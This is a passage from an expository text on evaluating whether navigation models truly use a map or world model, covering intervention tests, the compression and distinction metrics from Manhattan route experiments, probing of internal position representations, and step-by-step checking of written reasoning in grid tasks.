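If the agent goes through row 1 in nine of ten answers when the row is open and in two of ten when it is closed, Δ is 0.7. An agent that always writes route A has a Δ of 0. When the tester closes row 3 instead, the share of answers that use row 1 should stay about the same.

On a map of a real city, this test can also show whether a model relies on memory or on the map. If the tester removes a link between two stations, a model relying on a memorized network will still route through that link, while one that uses the map will take another route. The change has to look natural, since a bright red cross might attract attention that an ordinary wall would not. For an embodied agent without a map, closing a door should not change the start of the walk, because the agent has no information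 about the closure until the door comes into view.

An agent that passes the test at one passage may have learned only two routes and a single cue for switching between them, without reading the rest of the map. Repeating the test at many different passages makes this explanation less likely.

Luo and colleagues ran a related test on one MiniBehavior picture. They kept each model's written answer fixed, removed or moved objects in the picture, and recalculated the probability of every token. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the original picture and 0.3 with the edited one, its support from the picture is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. This shows which words depended on the picture, but not whether the model would write a different route for the edited picture, because its answer is fixed. Later words may also show little support because they rely on the model's earlier description of the picture.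 A single example is too little to compare training methods.

### Reconstructing the map behind the routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models that never see a map. Each training example gives a start, a destination and compass directions for a route between them through Manhattan. The street network in the data has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models learned by next-token prediction, the standard way to train a language model, not by reinforcement learning. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths ("noisy" routes), and one from random walks.

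All three models seemed to have learned the city's layout. Between 96 and 99 percent of their routes were valid, nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model knows where it is, however, because different places often allow the same turns. On the small map, an agent at (1,1) and one at (2,1) can both go only left or right, so checking the next move can't show whether a model knows which cell it is in. A longer series of moves can distinguish the two cells, since "right, right, up" reaches the goal from (2,1) but hits the building from (1,1).

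Vafa and colleagues built two measures on this idea. Compression tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Distinction tests whether the model finds the continuations that are possible after only one of two routes that lead to different situations. The next table gives the compression score, the recall for distinction, and the share of routes that stayed valid when the researchers randomly replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones.

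| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The model trained on shortest routes handled detours poorly. Its training routes average about 41 tokens, and with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes of that length would contain one. The failure rate rose from 1 to 31 percent, which suggests that one detour usually made a route fail.

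The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. For the random-walk model, they sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. A program kept the true intersections and added streets to fit the routes, using real streets wherever it could. The reconstructed map contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers instead added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

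A similar test would work for a VLM with a map image. The small map has 14 open cells, so there are 182 ordered pairs of start and goal to test. If a model writes route A correctly but gives a route straight through the hedge when asked to go from (2,1) to (2,3), it produced route A without using the hedge's location on the map.

### A faithful map and a lost position

An incoherent reconstruction could mean that the model has a bad map, or that it has a good map but fails to track its position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found evidence for a good map.

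Averaging the model's internal activity at each intersection and subtracting the overall average gave a characteristic pattern for every intersection. These patterns identified 99.6 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy on new rides. The model's internal state also contained the street connections. A simple readout used the current state and a legal move to find the correct next intersection 89.2 percent of the time.

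A model can store information without using it, so the researchers also changed the stored position. They removed the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the model's next move would have reached the destination from the new position. When they used patterns for random intersections instead, this happened in 8 percent of cases. This is strong evidence that the model uses its stored position to choose moves.

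Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to overlap between the patterns. On long rides that are still far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's pattern can take over. This is often harmless because intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns.

To test this explanation, they strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success under heavy detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The change removed about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves but only about a quarter of the detour failures. Losing track of position is therefore one cause of the failures. Those that remain may have other causes, or the repair may have been incomplete.

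The reply also doesn't show that the other two models had good maps. In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy, and the readout found the correct next intersection 23.5 percent of the time. Vafa and colleagues' own probe had identified that model's current intersection in 91 percent of test cases, so how poor the map looks depends on the measure. But the two teams agree on the ranking, and the model that almost always wrote the shortest route had a much poorer map than the one trained on aimless walks.

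Later work tries to improve the map by changing the training objective. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the shortest-route data but trains the model to predict several tokens ahead. It reports better compression and greater robustness to rare detours.

Random walks probably help because they include turns that no shortest route uses. Reinforcement learning might have a similar effect, since the agent also leaves the best route while exploring, but these experiments didn't test that.

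### Written reasoning as evidence

Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they give a route, but this text may not show how they chose it. A program can check the parts of the text that describe definite states. *SVoT* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write such descriptions. The model receives a picture of a grid, a written description of the starting state and a list of moves. For each move, it reasons about whether the move is possible, writes the new state, such as the player's coordinates, and draws the new picture. The rules of the grid determine the correct state, so a program can compare it with the state the model wrote.

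After supervised training, the researchers used GRPO with rewards for correct states and accurate pictures. A second version also rewarded the reasoning according to the share of expected statements it got right. The next table shows the percentage of five-by-five mazes on which each version gave the correct final position.

| Training | Conditions like training | Harder conditions, including longer move lists |
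|---|---|---|
| Supervised only, same number of epochs | 33.3 | 28.3 |
| GRPO, states and pictures | 76.7 | 33.3 |
| GRPO, reasoning as well | 80.0 | 41.7 |

Checking each step also shows where the model goes wrong. In a game where the player collects coloured balls, the version with the reasoning reward gave the player's new position correctly in 94.6 percent of steps on the largest grids under harder conditions, but described the collected balls correctly in only 44.7 percent. Checking only the final answer would show that the model had failed, but not that counting was the main problem.

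However, SVoT's model predicts the results of moves that someone else has chosen. Correct states therefore show that it can follow a route, but not why it would pick one. They don't show that it read the picture either, because it also receives the starting state in words.

When a model does choose, its actions can be inconsistent with its reasoning. VISOR's agent wrote coherent reasons for its choices but almost never stopped. In Luo and colleagues' MiniBehavior example, the GRPO-trained model gave a valid series of actions after reasoning that contradicted the rules of the environment. A reward based only on the final route is the same whatever reasoning came before it. Rewarding the reasoning makes it more accurate, but the model could still write a correct explanation and choose its route in some other way.

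A tester can find out whether the route depends on the text by editing the text. On the small map, the tester would stop the model before it writes its moves, insert the false statement that row 1 is closed, and let it continue. If the model still writes route A, the statement had no effect on the route. If it switches to route B, the route depends on the text about row 1, though the model may not have used the picture when it wrote the rest of the text.
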